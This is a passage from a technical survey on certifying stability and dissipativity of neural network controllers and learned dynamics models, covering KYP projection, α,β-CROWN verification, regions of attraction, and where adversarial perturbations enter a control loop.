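| Youla parameterization with a REN | For all weights, even before training | A stabilizing base controller and an observer | Designing both, and a gain limit if the model is inexact |
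| Learned supply rate | After the verifier finds no violation | The plant's equations and the full state | Formal verification, so far with small networks |

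## Constraining a learned model of the dynamics

All of these methods need equations for the plant, or at least a design model with a bound on its error. If nobody can write the equations, an engineer can record how the plant responds to various inputs and train a network to predict its motion. Such a model may fit the recordings well and still fail in a long simulation, because each prediction becomes the starting point of the next and small errors build up. The simulated state can then grow without bound even though the real plant's state stays bounded. If the engineer knows that the plant is stable or dissipates energy, they can constrain the model to have the same property.

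### Removing the motion that raises the Lyapunov function

Kolter and Manek (2019), in *Learning Stable Deep Dynamics Models*, train two networks together. One proposes a rate of change f̂(x), and the other computes a Lyapunov function V. The model then moves according to

f(x) = f̂(x) − ∇V · max{0, ∇Vᵀf̂(x) + αV(x)} / |∇V|²,

where ∇V is the gradient of V at x and α is a positive decay rate. The product ∇Vᵀf̂ is the rate at which V would change under the proposed motion. If V would already fall at a rate of αV or faster, the maximum is zero and the proposal stands. Otherwise, the formula subtracts just enough motion along the gradient to make V' equal to −αV.

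For example, at the state (1, 0), V = x₁² + x₂² has value 1 and gradient (2, 0). If the first network outputs the motion (0.5, 1), V would rise at a rate of 1. With α = 0.2, the formula changes only the component along the gradient, so the motion becomes (−0.1, 1) and V falls at a rate of 0.2.

Kolter and Manek build V from a network whose output is a convex function of the state, so the gradient of V is zero only at the equilibrium and the formula doesn't divide by zero anywhere else. They train both networks by gradient descent on the prediction error. The formula is built into the model, so the model is stable for any weights.

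The model is also stable from every starting state, even if the plant is not. Suppose the data come from the loop x' = x − 2 tanh(x), the first network learns it perfectly, and V = x²/2. With α = 0.2, the formula leaves the motion unchanged for |x| up to about 1.70. At x = 2.5, the state moves outwards at a rate of 0.53 in the true loop but inwards at 0.25 in the model. A simulation from that point would therefore show the state returning to zero when in the real loop it diverges.

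The formula covers only motion without inputs. The system x' = −x + xu is stable for u = 0, but a constant input of 2 turns it into x' = x, whose nonzero solutions grow exponentially. A model with inputs therefore needs dissipativity.

### Adjusting the weights after training

Xu and Sivaranjani (2023), in *Learning Dissipative Neural Dynamical Systems*, leave the training itself unconstrained. Their target is incremental dissipativity, which applies the dissipation inequality to the difference between two trajectories. The biases cancel in this difference, so a condition on the weights is enough. The method has three steps:

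1. Train a network on the data without any constraint.
2. Find the weights closest to the trained ones that satisfy a matrix inequality, derived from bounds on the slopes of the activation functions.
3. Freeze these weights and retrain the biases on new data to recover the fit.

Xu and Sivaranjani tested their method on a Duffing oscillator, a mass on a spring that stiffens as it stretches, with x₁' = x₂ and x₂' = −x₂ − (1 + x₁²)x₁ + u. The network had 16 hidden neurons and learned from three noisy simulated trajectories of 10,000 points each. The unconstrained model followed the oscillator closely, but they could not establish incremental passivity for it, although the oscillator has this property. The second step moved the 128 weights by a total distance of 1.44. After the third step, the model's plotted trajectories again lay close to the true ones. The paper gives no numerical prediction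 errors, so the loss in accuracy is unknown.

The certificate has a more serious problem, because the paper's definition of incremental dissipativity contains no storage function. It requires the supply rate to be nonnegative at every instant, for any difference Δy between two outputs and any difference Δu between two inputs. For passivity, the supply rate is essentially Δy · Δu, which is −1 when Δy = 1 and Δu = −1, so no network can satisfy the condition. Even a real mass on a spring violates it whenever the mass moves against the applied force and gives back stored energy. Xu and Sivaranjani's reported solution therefore cannot satisfy the inequality as printed. The three steps may well work with a corrected condition, but the Duffing example does not show this.

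### The Kalman–Yakubovich–Popov projection

Okamoto and Kojima (2024), in *Learning Deep Dissipative Dynamics*, enforce dissipativity during training. Their model is x' = f(x) + g(x)u with output y = h(x), where f, g and h are neural networks. The supply rate is

s(u, y) = yᵀQy + 2yᵀSu + uᵀRu,

and the engineer chooses the matrices Q, S and R.

The method rests on the nonlinear Kalman–Yakubovich–Popov (KYP) lemma. With V as the storage function, dissipativity means that the surplus s − V' is never negative. For a model of this form, the surplus is a quadratic function of u, and a quadratic function that is never negative can be written as a square. According to the lemma, a system whose states can all be reached from zero is dissipative if and only if

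s(u, y) − V' = |ℓ(x) + W(x)u|²

for some storage function V and some functions ℓ and W. For the earlier example x' = −x + d with output x, storage x² and supply d² − x², the surplus is (d − x)², so ℓ = −x and W = 1.

Comparing the terms with and without u gives two equations:

∇Vᵀf = hᵀQh − |ℓ|² and ∇Vᵀg = 2(hᵀS − ℓᵀ√R).

These conditions determine only the components of f and g along the gradient of V. The projection replaces these components with the required values and leaves the components perpendicular to the gradient unchanged. With a supply rate of zero and a suitable ℓ, the projection reduces to Kolter and Manek's formula without the decay term.

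A model with one state has no perpendicular direction, so the equations determine the whole model. With V = x², y = x, a gain limit of 1 and ℓ = −kx, the projection gives x' = −(1 + k²)x/2 + ku, whatever f and g the networks output. The gain of this system is 2k/(1 + k²), which never exceeds 1. Training can still fit the data by changing k, because ℓ is also a neural network.

Okamoto and Kojima tested the method on a mass-spring-damper system, on damped pendulums with two and three links, and on a simulated fluid flow past a cylinder. The table gives the prediction error for new inputs of the same type as in training, averaged over five runs.

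| System | Training signals | Unconstrained model | Dissipative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass, spring and damper | 100 | 0.250 | 0.212 |
| | 1,000 | 0.029 | 0.060 |
| Two-link pendulum | 100 | 0.093 | 0.105 |
| | 1,000 | 0.038 | 0.063 |
| Three-link pendulum | 100 | 0.162 | 0.186 |
| | 1,000 | 0.066 | 0.064 |
| Fluid | 100 | 0.058 | 0.117 |
| | 200 | 0.098 | 0.090 |

Dissipativity did not generally improve these predictions. Many of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs, and training the dissipative model took 1.7 to 2.8 times as long. A stricter model, which sets the surplus to exactly zero, reduced the error on the mass and spring from 0.250 to 0.077 with 100 training signals. However, its supply rate contained the plant's exact energy balance, including the friction coefficient, and its advantage disappeared with 1,000 signals.

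Dissipativity helps in long simulations. Okamoto and Kojima trained the models on signals of 100 steps and then tested them on much longer ones. The unconstrained pendulum model and a model that was stable only without inputs both began to diverge after about 200 steps, while the dissipative model stayed bounded.

### Dissipativity by construction in discrete time

Okamoto and Kojima simulate their models with Euler's method, which moves the state in a straight line during each time step. This can break a guarantee proved in continuous time. For example, the frictionless oscillator q' = v, v' = −q keeps q² + v² constant, but each Euler step of 0.1 raises it by 1%. After 100 steps, q² + v² is 2.7 times its starting value.

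Luong and Moon (2026), in *Learning Dissipative Dynamics with Dissipativity-by-Construction Discrete-Time Neural Networks*, avoid this problem with a network that computes the next state directly. They apply the storage function ΔxᵀPΔx to the difference between two trajectories and use slope bounds to derive a matrix inequality on the weights. They then construct weights that satisfy this inequality from free parameters, just as one can generate stable matrices A. Gradient descent updates the free parameters, and explicit formulas convert them into the matrix P, the multipliers and the weights. Training needs neither a semidefinite program nor a solver for differential equations.

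They compared this network with an unconstrained one on a mass-spring-damper system and on two- and three-joint arms. The table gives mean errors in units of 0.01.

| System | Training data | Unconstrained, 100 samples | Dissipative, 100 samples | Unconstrained, 200 samples | Dissipative, 200 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass and spring | noisy | 38.9 | 14.3 | 5.02 | 4.42 |
| | clean | 11.1 | 8.21 | 2.53 | 3.06 |
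| Two joints | noisy | 32.8 | 15.3 | 10.3 | 11.2 |
| | clean | 23.2 | 14.7 | 6.96 | 11.0 |
| Three joints | noisy | 20.0 | 6.9 | 5.3 | 5.95 |
| | clean | 10.3 | 5.84 | 2.44 | 5.79 |

The dissipative network was more accurate than the unconstrained one in all six settings with 100 samples, but less accurate in five of them with 200. For the three-joint arm with clean data, doubling the data cut the unconstrained network's error by three quarters but hardly changed the dissipative network's. The constraint makes up for scarce data, but it also seems to limit how far the error can fall.

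One possible cause is the timing of the measurements. If a mass is at rest when a step begins, the product of force and velocity is zero, yet the force adds energy during the step. A mass on a spring is therefore not passive in discrete time if each force is paired with the velocity at the start of its step. For a discrete-time model to be passive, the force must affect the output within the same step, and Luong and Moon's construction includes a direct term for this. If their data pair forces with starting velocities, the network has to learn a property that the sampled plant lacks.

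Training is much faster than with the KYP projection. When Luong and Moon ran Okamoto and Kojima's code on the mass and spring, training took 6.3 hours and the error was 0.108. Luong and Moon's own network took about eight minutes and had an error of 0.031. But all three test systems are linear, because the equations for the arms have constant inertia and stiffness matrices. In a real arm, the inertia changes with the position of the joints and gravity adds sine terms, so the method still needs a test on a nonlinear plant.

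### Chaotic systems

Incremental dissipativity rules out chaos, in which nearby trajectories separate exponentially while staying in a bounded region. If two trajectories of Luong and Moon's network receive the same inputs, the supply rate for their difference cannot be positive, so the stored energy of the difference cannot grow. The weight norms that Drgoňa and colleagues recommend for models without inputs also rule out chaos. If every weight matrix has a norm below 1 and no activation function has a slope above 1, each step brings any two trajectories closer together.

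Forecasts of a chaotic system soon diverge from the true trajectory, so researchers try to reproduce the system's long-term statistics instead. Most trajectories of such a system end up on a strange attractor, a set with a complicated shape on which they keep moving without ever repeating. To estimate the statistics, a model has to run for a very long time without its state growing without bound. Researchers in this area call a system "dissipative" if every trajectory approaches a bounded set and never leaves it after entering. This meaning differs from the one based on a supply rate.

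*Learning Dissipative Dynamics in Chaotic Systems* (2021) encourages dissipativity by adding a loss term that pulls predictions inwards for states on a shell around the attractor. Like other penalties, this term does not guarantee dissipativity. *Learning Chaotic Dynamics with Embedded Dissipativity* (Tang, Sapsis and Azizan, 2024) instead uses a Lyapunov condition on a function V of the state. If V grows without limit as the state does, and V' < 0 wherever V exceeds some number c, then every trajectory approaches the set where V ≤ c. Inside this set V may rise and fall, so the motion can be chaotic.

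The Lorenz system, a simplified model of convection in the atmosphere, shows how this works:

x' = 10(y − x), y' = x(28 − z) − y, z' = xy − (8/3)z.

It has three equilibria, all of them unstable, so a model with one stable equilibrium would be wrong in an essential way. Take V = x² + y² + (z − 38)². The products of different variables cancel, which leaves

V' = −2[10x² + y² + (8/3)(z − 19)² − 963].

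V can therefore rise only inside the ellipsoid where the first three terms in the brackets sum to less than 963. The largest value of V on this ellipsoid is about 1,540, so every trajectory ends up in the ball of radius 39.3 around (0, 0, 38), although nearby trajectories on the attractor inside this ball keep separating.

For the Lorenz equations, one can find V by hand. Tang, Sapsis and Azizan learn it together with the dynamics and use a projection to prevent trajectories outside the set from moving further out. An extra loss term keeps the set small, so it also gives an outer estimate of the attractor. They report long forecasts that stay bounded and have the right statistics for Lorenz 96, a larger system of the same kind, and for a truncated version of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard example of chaos in space and time.

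Goertzen, Tang and Azizan (2025), in *ECO*, extend the idea to models that predict a whole field, such as the velocity of a fluid on a grid. If w is the present field and w⁺ the next one, the model must satisfy

V(w⁺) ≤ α max{V(w), c}, with 0 < α < 1.

Suppose w is a single number, V = w², c = 100 and α = 0.9. From w = 5, the next state can be anywhere between about −9.5 and 9.5. From w = 20, V has to fall by at least 10% per step, so |w| drops below 10 within 14 steps.

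If the network's prediction exceeds the limit, a closed formula moves it onto the ellipsoid where V equals the limit. The result is generally not the nearest permitted point, but computing it requires no iterations. To keep the formula differentiable, Goertzen and colleagues replace the sharp switch between corrected and uncorrected predictions with a smooth one of steepness k. Some predictions then exceed the limit slightly, so they compensate with a smaller α. For k = 10, their theorem allows any α below about 0.93. They report stable long forecasts for the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky and Navier–Stokes equations, and describe their guarantee as the first of its kind for learned models of chaotic systems.

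Boundedness alone is a weak requirement. Even a model that sends every state straight to the centre of the ellipsoid meets it, so the statistics still have to come from the data. The learned set also bounds the model's attractor, but it bounds the real system's attractor only if the model is accurate enough.

### From the model to the plant

These methods produce a stable model from any data, so a stable model is not evidence that the plant is stable. Suppose an engineer wrongly assumes that the unstable plant from earlier, x' = x + u, is stable and applies Kolter and Manek's formula with V = x²/2 and α = 0.2. Even from perfect data, the formula gives the model x' = −0.1x + u, which wrongly implies that the plant needs no control.

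In this example, the mistake would show up as a large prediction error that more data cannot reduce. But a good fit does not prove that the assumed property is true. Okamoto and Kojima also applied their strict energy balance to the two-link pendulum, where it is wrong because the measurements leave out part of the friction. With 100 training signals, the constrained model's error was 0.163, compared with 0.093 for the unconstrained model. With 1,000 signals, both errors were 0.038. The constrained network may have compensated through its internal state.

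To carry a certificate over to the plant, one needs a bound on the model error. Suppose the learned model is x' = x + u, the controller is u = −2 tanh(x), and the true loop is

x' = x − 2 tanh(x) + w,

where w is everything the model gets wrong. On |x| ≤ 1, tanh(x)/x is at least 0.762, so without the error the state moves towards zero at a rate of at least 0.523|x|. With the storage function V = x²/0.523, this gives

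V' ≤ −2x² + 2xw/0.523 ≤ (1.91w)² − x²,

since 1/0.523 is about 1.91. The L2 gain from w to x is therefore at most 1.91 as long as the state stays in the interval.

The error in turn depends on the state, which closes a second feedback loop. Let β be a bound on the gain from x to w. An error of size 1 produces a state of size at most 1.91, which produces a new error of size at most 1.91β. The loop is stable if 1.91β < 1, or β < 0.523, because each pass then shrinks the signal. This is the small-gain condition. If |w| ≤ β|x| also holds at every instant, V falls throughout the interval, so the state cannot leave it.

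Three possible plants illustrate the condition:

- If the plant is x' = 1.4x + u, the error is 0.4x. The product of the gains is 0.76, so the certificate holds.
- If the plant is x' = 1.6x + u, the error is 0.6x and the product is 1.15. The test fails, and rightly so, because at x = 1 the state moves outwards at a rate of 0.08.
- If the plant is x' = 0.4x + u, the error is −0.6x and the test fails again, although this loop is more stable than the model. A gain bound ignores the sign of the error.

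For plants with many states, the model error enters the LMI as an uncertainty block. Junnarkar and colleagues used a block with a gain of at most 0.1 for the flexible rod, so the rest of the loop must have a gain below 10 from the block's output back to its input.

The errors in the tables cannot serve as β because they are averages over test signals, and β has to hold for every state in the region. Suppose an engineer measures the rate of change at points 0.02 apart on |x| ≤ 1 and finds errors of at most 0.01. If the error changes by at most 1 per unit of x, it cannot exceed 0.02 anywhere between these points. This limit on how fast the error changes is an assumption about the plant. Even then, an error of 0.02 may remain at x = 0, where the bound β|x| allows none. The certificate therefore guarantees only that the state ends up within 1.91 × 0.02, or about 0.04, of zero. The number of measurements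 also grows quickly with the number of states, from about 100 for one state to about 100 million for four at the same spacing.

Physics sometimes provides a bound that does not depend on the learned model. A mass with springs and dampers is passive from force to velocity, whatever its parameters. A controller that applies a force of −k times the velocity, with k positive, removes energy from every such plant. A learned model can help choose a k that brings the mass to rest quickly, and errors in the model then affect performance but not stability.

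## Measuring the certified region and how far it falls short

An engineer uses the certified region to determine how far from the operating point the plant may start. The region's size depends on the proof as well as on the controller. For one pendulum controller, changing only the method of proof made the region 51 times larger.

### Finding the largest sublevel set

Once the storage function V is fixed, the candidates for the region are its sublevel sets V ≤ ρ, one for each number ρ. Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, work in discrete time and impose two conditions on such a set. Both must hold at every state in the set, for every disturbance up to a stated size and for every uncertainty that the design model allows:

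- invariance: the next state also satisfies V ≤ ρ;
- performance: V rises during the step by no more than the supply rate.

Invariance keeps the state in the set, so the performance condition applies again at the next step. Summing this condition over all steps gives the dissipation inequality for the whole run.

Bisection can find the largest suitable ρ. For the loop x' = x − 2 tanh(x) with V = x², the search starts with the range from 0 to 9 and tests the midpoint at each step. The test fails at 4.5, succeeds at 2.25 and 3.375, fails at 3.94 and succeeds at 3.66. After these five tests the certified interval is |x| ≤ 1.912, and the true limit is 1.915.

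Bisection relies on smaller sets being easier to certify, which is not always true under disturbances. If a disturbance of size up to 0.1 is added to x', the interval |x| ≤ r is invariant only for r between about 0.101 and 1.79. Below that range, the disturbance can push the state out of the interval. The search should therefore start from a level that has already passed the test.

In the LMI approach, the S-procedure turns both conditions into matrix inequalities. One multiplier is multiplied by ρ, so Junnarkar and colleagues bisect on ρ, solving a semidefinite program at each fixed value. Like Yin and colleagues, they also try a grid of ranges for the local sector bounds.

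### Four causes of a small region

Quadratic constraints admit many functions besides the actual one, which is why describing one neuron as two shrank the certified interval of the tanh loop from 1.915 to at most 1.29. These extra functions make the certified region unnecessarily small when the constraint replaces a known function, such as the sine in a pendulum, but not when it describes a real uncertainty, because the proof is then meant to cover every function within the bound.

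The shape of the storage function matters too, because the ellipsoids of a quadratic V may fit the true region badly. If the true region is a square, the largest ellipse inside it covers 79% of the area. The largest ellipsoid inside a cube covers 31% of the volume in four dimensions, 8% in six, and 1.6% in eight.

An actuator limit shrinks the true region. For the plant x' = x + u with |u| ≤ 2, no controller can bring the state back from |x| ≥ 2. The limit also weakens an LMI proof. If the region includes states where the controller commands twice the torque the motor can deliver, the sector for the saturation has a lower slope of 1/2. The proof must then allow for the motor delivering only half the commanded torque at every state, even near upright, where it delivers all of it.

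Finally, the controller itself may stabilize only a small region. For example, projection can leave the weight c in x' = x − c tanh(x) at 1.313. The true region of attraction is then |x| < 1, and no proof can certify a larger one. With c = 2, the region grows to |x| < 1.915, close to the limit of |x| < 2 that the actuator sets.

### Bounding a function over a box

A verifier that avoids sector bounds on known functions has to work with the functions themselves. The most widely used tool for this in recent work on neural controllers is α,β-CROWN, originally developed to check image classifiers. Given a function F and a box of inputs, it tries to prove that F is positive everywhere in the box. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how to write control problems in this form.

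In the tanh loop with x > 0, V = x²/2 falls wherever F(x) = 2 tanh(x) − x is positive. Suppose we want to prove that F is positive for x between 0.1 and 1.8. The crudest approach bounds each term separately. Since 2 tanh(x) is at least 0.199 and x is at most 1.8, F is at least −1.6, which is too weak to show that F is positive. The approach succeeds only if we split the interval into at least six pieces and bound the terms on each.

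Bound propagation keeps the dependence on x by using linear functions as bounds. For positive x, the graph of tanh bends downwards, so between 0.1 and 1.8 it lies above the straight line through its endpoints. Replacing tanh with this line turns F into a linear function that is 0.099 at one end and 0.094 at the other. Both values are positive, so the proof is complete without any cuts.

The verifier needs an upper and a lower line for every neuron. If the input x of a ReLU lies between −1 and 2, its output is at most (2/3)(x + 1) and at least αx, for any α from 0 to 1. The verifier starts at the output of F and works backwards, choosing the upper or lower line for each neuron according to the sign of its coefficient. The result is a linear function that lies below F on the whole box, and its minimum there is easy to compute. The pass takes about as much computation as a gradient. The verifier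 can also adjust the slopes α to tighten the bound.

If the bound is not positive, the verifier cuts the box in two and tries again on each half, a method called branch and bound. Linear bounds become tighter on smaller boxes, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. A good choice is to cut along the variable that contributes most to the variation of the linear bound. Before any of this, the verifier runs a gradient search for a state that violates the condition, because finding one ends the attempt immediately. If time runs out before the verifier finds a proof or a violation, the result is inconclusive.

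The condition has to be rewritten because a sublevel set is not a box. In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) ask the verifier to prove that, for every state in a box, either V ≥ ρ, or V falls fast enough and the next state stays in the box. Earlier methods required V to decrease throughout the box and then took the largest sublevel set inside it. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the plant has two states and moves straight towards zero, with V = |x|². The older approach certifies only the disc inside the square |x₁|, |x₂| ≤ 1, while theirs certifies the whole square, which is 27% larger.

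Other verifiers also cut the state space into boxes. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* represents each ReLU exactly, with a binary variable for whether the neuron is active, and uses linear bounds only for the plant. After a box passes, the method checks successive rings around it, which can enlarge the certified region without retraining. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, add bounds on second and third derivatives. Halving a box's width typically cuts the error of a constant bound to a half, a linear bound to a quarter and a quadratic bound to an eighth, so higher-order bounds need fewer boxes.

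### Training on counterexamples

The gradient search used to find violations can also guide training. Counterexample-guided training alternates between finding states that violate the condition and changing the networks to remove the violations. Random sampling is not enough to find these states, because they may occupy a region so thin that samples almost never land in it. Yang and colleagues found that gradient search is enough during training, so the verifier, which takes more compute, has to run only at the end.

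Junnarkar and colleagues start from a controller and a quadratic storage function that they obtained with LMIs. They then train a storage function of the form

V(x) = xᵀPx · (1 + a tanh(ψ(x) − ψ(0))),

where ψ is a neural network and a is 0.5 or 0.25. With a = 0.5, the second factor always lies between 0.5 and 1.5. V is therefore positive away from zero for any weights, and its sublevel sets are bounded but need not be ellipsoids.

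The training loss has three parts. The first two penalize violations at random points and at the worst points found by the gradient search. The third makes the region grow by penalizing each fixed "anchor" state that lies outside the current sublevel set. The anchors are near the edge of the initial region, some inside and some outside. When the search has found no violation for several rounds, the algorithm simulates the loop from a larger box and extends the training box to cover the trajectories that converge. Training stops when the box no longer grows.

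A network that passes the gradient search can still be hard to verify, so certified training includes the verifier's bounds, which are differentiable, in the loss. Li and colleagues report in their tutorial that, for a planar quadrotor, the verifier could check a model trained this way five times faster than one trained on counterexamples alone.

### One pendulum, four certificates

Junnarkar and colleagues compare the two kinds of proof on an inverted pendulum with a mass of 0.15 kilograms and a length of 0.5 metres. The motor can deliver 0.75 newton metres, about 2% more than the largest torque that gravity exerts. They obtained the controller, a RINN with eight ReLU neurons and two memory states, from an LMI that did not include the torque limit.

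In the first experiment, a disturbance of up to 0.075 newton metres acts on the motor torque, and the certificate bounds the L2 gain from the disturbance to the pendulum's state by 100. When the pendulum is at rest at 1.2 radians, gravity and the largest disturbance together exert more torque than the motor can deliver.

The second experiment replaces the disturbance with an unknown block that adds or subtracts up to 25% of the commanded torque, and the loop must be stable for every such block. The table gives areas in rad·rad/s and times in minutes, including training.

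| Certificate | Area, L2 gain | Time, L2 gain | Area, robust stability | Time, robust stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMI | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| α,β-CROWN, same controller and V | 8.2 | 9 | 6.0 | 21 |
| V trained, same controller | 10.8 | 36 | 7.1 | 106 |
| V and controller trained | 12.5 | 32 | 8.1 | 115 |

For the L2 gain, the final region is 78 times as large as the LMI's. Changing the verifier enlarges the region by a factor of 51, training V by a further factor of 1.32, and training the controller as well by a further factor of 1.16.

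The first two rows use the same controller and the same V, so the factor of 51 between them measures how much certified area is lost by using quadratic constraints. Both regions are ellipses of the same shape, and the larger is about seven times as long in every direction. The LMI replaces the sine, the torque limit and the neurons with sector bounds, and the experiment does not show how much each contributes to the loss. Repeating both proofs without the torque limit would separate the loss due to its sector bound from the rest. The physical effect of the torque limit does not appear in any of the factors, because the limit is the same in all four rows.

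The factor of 1.32 is an upper estimate of how much the ellipsoidal shape shrinks the certified region. The initial matrix P came from an LMI that was not designed to make this region large, and training changes P as well as ψ, so some of the gain may come from a better ellipsoid. The last factor could mean either that the initial controller limited the region only modestly or that training did not find a much better one. Junnarkar and colleagues do not report how results vary between random seeds, so a 16% gain from one setup is weaker evidence than a 51-fold gain.

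The verifier accounts for very little of the remaining shortfall. For the initial controller and V, the gradient search finds violations as soon as the area exceeds the certified 8.2. After training, the search finds no violations up to an area of 13.1, and the verifier certifies 12.5, so better bounds could add at most about 5% with this V. The true region of attraction may be much larger, but the paper does not measure it.

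Changing the verifier matters less for robust stability, where it multiplies the area by about 7.5. The LMI certifies a larger area for robust stability than for the L2 gain, while α,β-CROWN does the opposite. The LMI may certify less for the L2 gain because, without a disturbance, the gain condition requires V to fall by at least |e|² at each step, which leaves less margin for loose sectors. α,β-CROWN loses area for robust stability because it has to cover every plant in the uncertain family.

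All these areas are projections onto the pendulum's angle and velocity. The closed loop has four states, those two and two for the controller's memory. An angle and velocity pair counts as certified if V ≤ ρ for at least one value of the memory, so the certified region may be smaller when the memory starts at zero.

### The ball around the origin

α,β-CROWN proves strict inequalities, but at the equilibrium both sides of the performance condition are zero. In the tanh loop, F(0) = 0, so no lower bound for F can be positive on an interval that contains zero. Junnarkar and colleagues therefore leave out the points where the squared length of the vector of state, uncertainty output and disturbance is below about 0.001. This is a ball with a radius of about 0.03.

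Without a proof inside the ball, convergence to the equilibrium does not follow. For example, the loop x' = 0.0009x − x³ moves inwards wherever |x| > 0.03, but it settles at 0.03 or −0.03 rather than at zero. A gain bound has a similar gap, since a small violation at every step could add up over a long run.

A trajectory that enters the ball can leave it again, but Wei and colleagues derive a limit on how far it can go in continuous time. If V = xᵀPx and the largest eigenvalue of P is 100 times the smallest, a trajectory that reaches a ball of radius 0.03 can later move out to a radius of 0.3 but no further. In discrete time the state might also jump out of the ball in a single step, so the argument needs a bound on the size of that jump.

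A separate local proof can close the gap. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* gives one for a levitated iron ball. The verifier dReal covers the region outside a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium. The linearized loop is stable, and bounds on second derivatives show that the nonlinear terms are too weak to destabilize the loop within a radius of 0.0617, which is larger than the neighbourhood that dReal leaves out. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (Bechihi and Kapnopoulos, 2025) also adds a separate analysis near the origin, for a Lyapunov function with a quadratic part and a neural part.

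An LMI proof holds all the way to the origin, so it has no such hole. For the untrained pendulum controller, the two proofs use the same V and could be joined. If the LMI's small ellipsoid contains every state within 0.03 of the origin, it covers everything that α,β-CROWN left out. After training, V is no longer quadratic, so joining the proofs would need a new local certificate.

### How large the systems are

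The work of dividing a state space into boxes grows quickly with its dimension, because halving a box along every axis gives 4 boxes for two states and 256 for eight. Yang and colleagues' verification took 33 seconds for a pendulum with two states, 1.1 hours for a planar quadrotor with six, and 8.9 hours for a quadrotor that measures distances along six lidar rays. Including the neural observer that estimates its state, the lidar quadrotor's closed loop has eight dimensions, while earlier neural certificates had covered at most four.

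These certificates are for discrete time, where the verifier only compares V at two successive states. In continuous time it must bound the product of the gradient of V and the state's rate of change, and linear bounds on products are loose. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) extended α,β-CROWN to handle such products. For systems with two state variables, the extended verifier finished in three to four seconds, while dReal took between two minutes and eleven hours.

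| Source | System | Dimensions | Property proved | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Planar quadrotor | 6 | Convergence | 1.1 hours |
| Yang and colleagues | Quadrotor with lidar and observer | 8 | Convergence | 8.9 hours |
| Li and colleagues (2025) | Pole on a cart | 4 | Entry into a small invariant set | 21 hours |
| Li and colleagues (2025) | Planar quadrotor | 6 | Invariance only | 58 hours |
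| Junnarkar and colleagues | Trained pendulum with memory | 4 | L2 gain | 26 minutes |
| Junnarkar and colleagues | Trained pendulum with memory | 4 | Robust stability | 96 minutes |

The times are not a ranking of the methods, because the regions differ greatly in size. Li and colleagues aim for large regions and use a theorem by Zubov to guide training. Zubov's theorem describes a function W that is 0 at the equilibrium, lies between 0 and 1 elsewhere in the region of attraction, and tends to 1 at its boundary. One such function is

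W(x) = tanh(a ∫ |x(t)|² dt),

where a is a positive number and the integral runs along the whole trajectory that starts at x. For the tanh loop with a = 0.1, W is about 0.07 at x = 1 and 0.62 at x = 1.8, and it approaches 1 at 1.915. An ordinary Lyapunov function does not mark the boundary in this way.

Training a network to approximate W therefore gives a running estimate of where the region ends. Li and colleagues take half their training points from inside this estimate and half from outside. In high dimensions, random samples would almost never land inside. For the pole on a cart, the final region fills less than 1% of the training box. They also enlarge the box as training goes on, and use counterexamples only in a second stage. When they sampled at random or skipped the first stage, no controller for the cart passed verification.

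For a pendulum with a strong motor, the certified region had an average volume of 2,947, compared with 71 for Yang and colleagues' method. With a weak motor, the volumes were 1,169 and 217. Part of the difference arises because the older method trained within fixed boxes, and its regions could not extend beyond them.

The paper reports a region for the planar quadrotor about 150,000 times as large as the best earlier one, a factor of about 7 along each of the six dimensions. This region is not certified. A gradient search found no violations in it, but the verifier proved invariance only for a smaller sublevel set and did not prove convergence. For a quadrotor with 12 states, the evidence is more than a million simulated trajectories, all of which converged. If the starting points were independent and random, fewer than about 3 in a million starting points very likely fail, but the simulations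 do not rule out failures.

Yang and colleagues' eight-dimensional loop thus remains the largest of these systems with a formal proof of convergence. More recent papers mostly extend the method in other directions. Wei and colleagues cover disturbances whose size may depend on the state, and test their method on six systems, including a planar quadrotor. *Safe and Robust Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems* (2026) starts with a small certified region and enlarges it in steps while allowing for uncertainty and limits on the state. *SCORE* (2026) handles large systems but does not give a deterministic proof. It samples states where V' is high and uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate the largest value V' can take. The result holds at a chosen confidence level and depends on assumptions about the shape of V' near its maximum.

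### Where LMIs remain useful

The LMI check of the pendulum took about two seconds, while α,β-CROWN took nine minutes for the same controller and V. Methods that check the weights throughout training depend on the LMI's speed, because a thousand checks would take about half an hour with the LMI and more than six days with α,β-CROWN.

LMIs can also handle some uncertainties that the verifier cannot yet. α,β-CROWN requires a box of inputs, so Junnarkar and colleagues write the unknown torque as 0.25 times the command times a number between −1 and 1. This works because the bound holds at every instant. The modelling error of the flexible rod satisfies only an integral constraint, which can be included directly in an LMI. Junnarkar and colleagues leave support for such constraints in their method to future work.

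Most of the verified controllers also need a good starting point. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* notes that joint training from random weights often fails to converge, and begins by imitating a linear controller. An LMI can provide a certified controller and a V that training can reshape. Even a certified region of 0.16 is enough for this purpose, because in the pendulum experiment α,β-CROWN certified a region of 8.2 with the same V before any training.

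## Which adversarial perturbations the certificate covers

The certificate applies only if the plant starts inside the certified region and any later perturbations of the loop are of the kind and size that the proof allows. An adversarial perturbation is one that someone chooses to do the most harm, such as a series of false sensor readings timed to tip a pendulum over. Random noise seldom produces such a series. The proof holds for the worst perturbation within its limits, so it covers adversarial perturbations within those limits as well as random ones.

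### Where a perturbation enters

An attacker can reach a control loop in four places:

- *Actuator.* The motor delivers something other than the commanded torque.
- *Sensor.* The controller receives a false measurement.
- *Plant.* A parameter such as a mass or a friction coefficient changes.
- *Weights.* Someone alters the stored numbers of the network.

Each kind of perturbation needs its own term in the stability condition. Additive errors at the actuator or sensor enter as the disturbance d. Changed plant parameters and scaled commands enter through the uncertainty block Δ. The usual conditions treat the weights as exact numbers, so altered weights need either a new check of the condition or their own uncertainty block.

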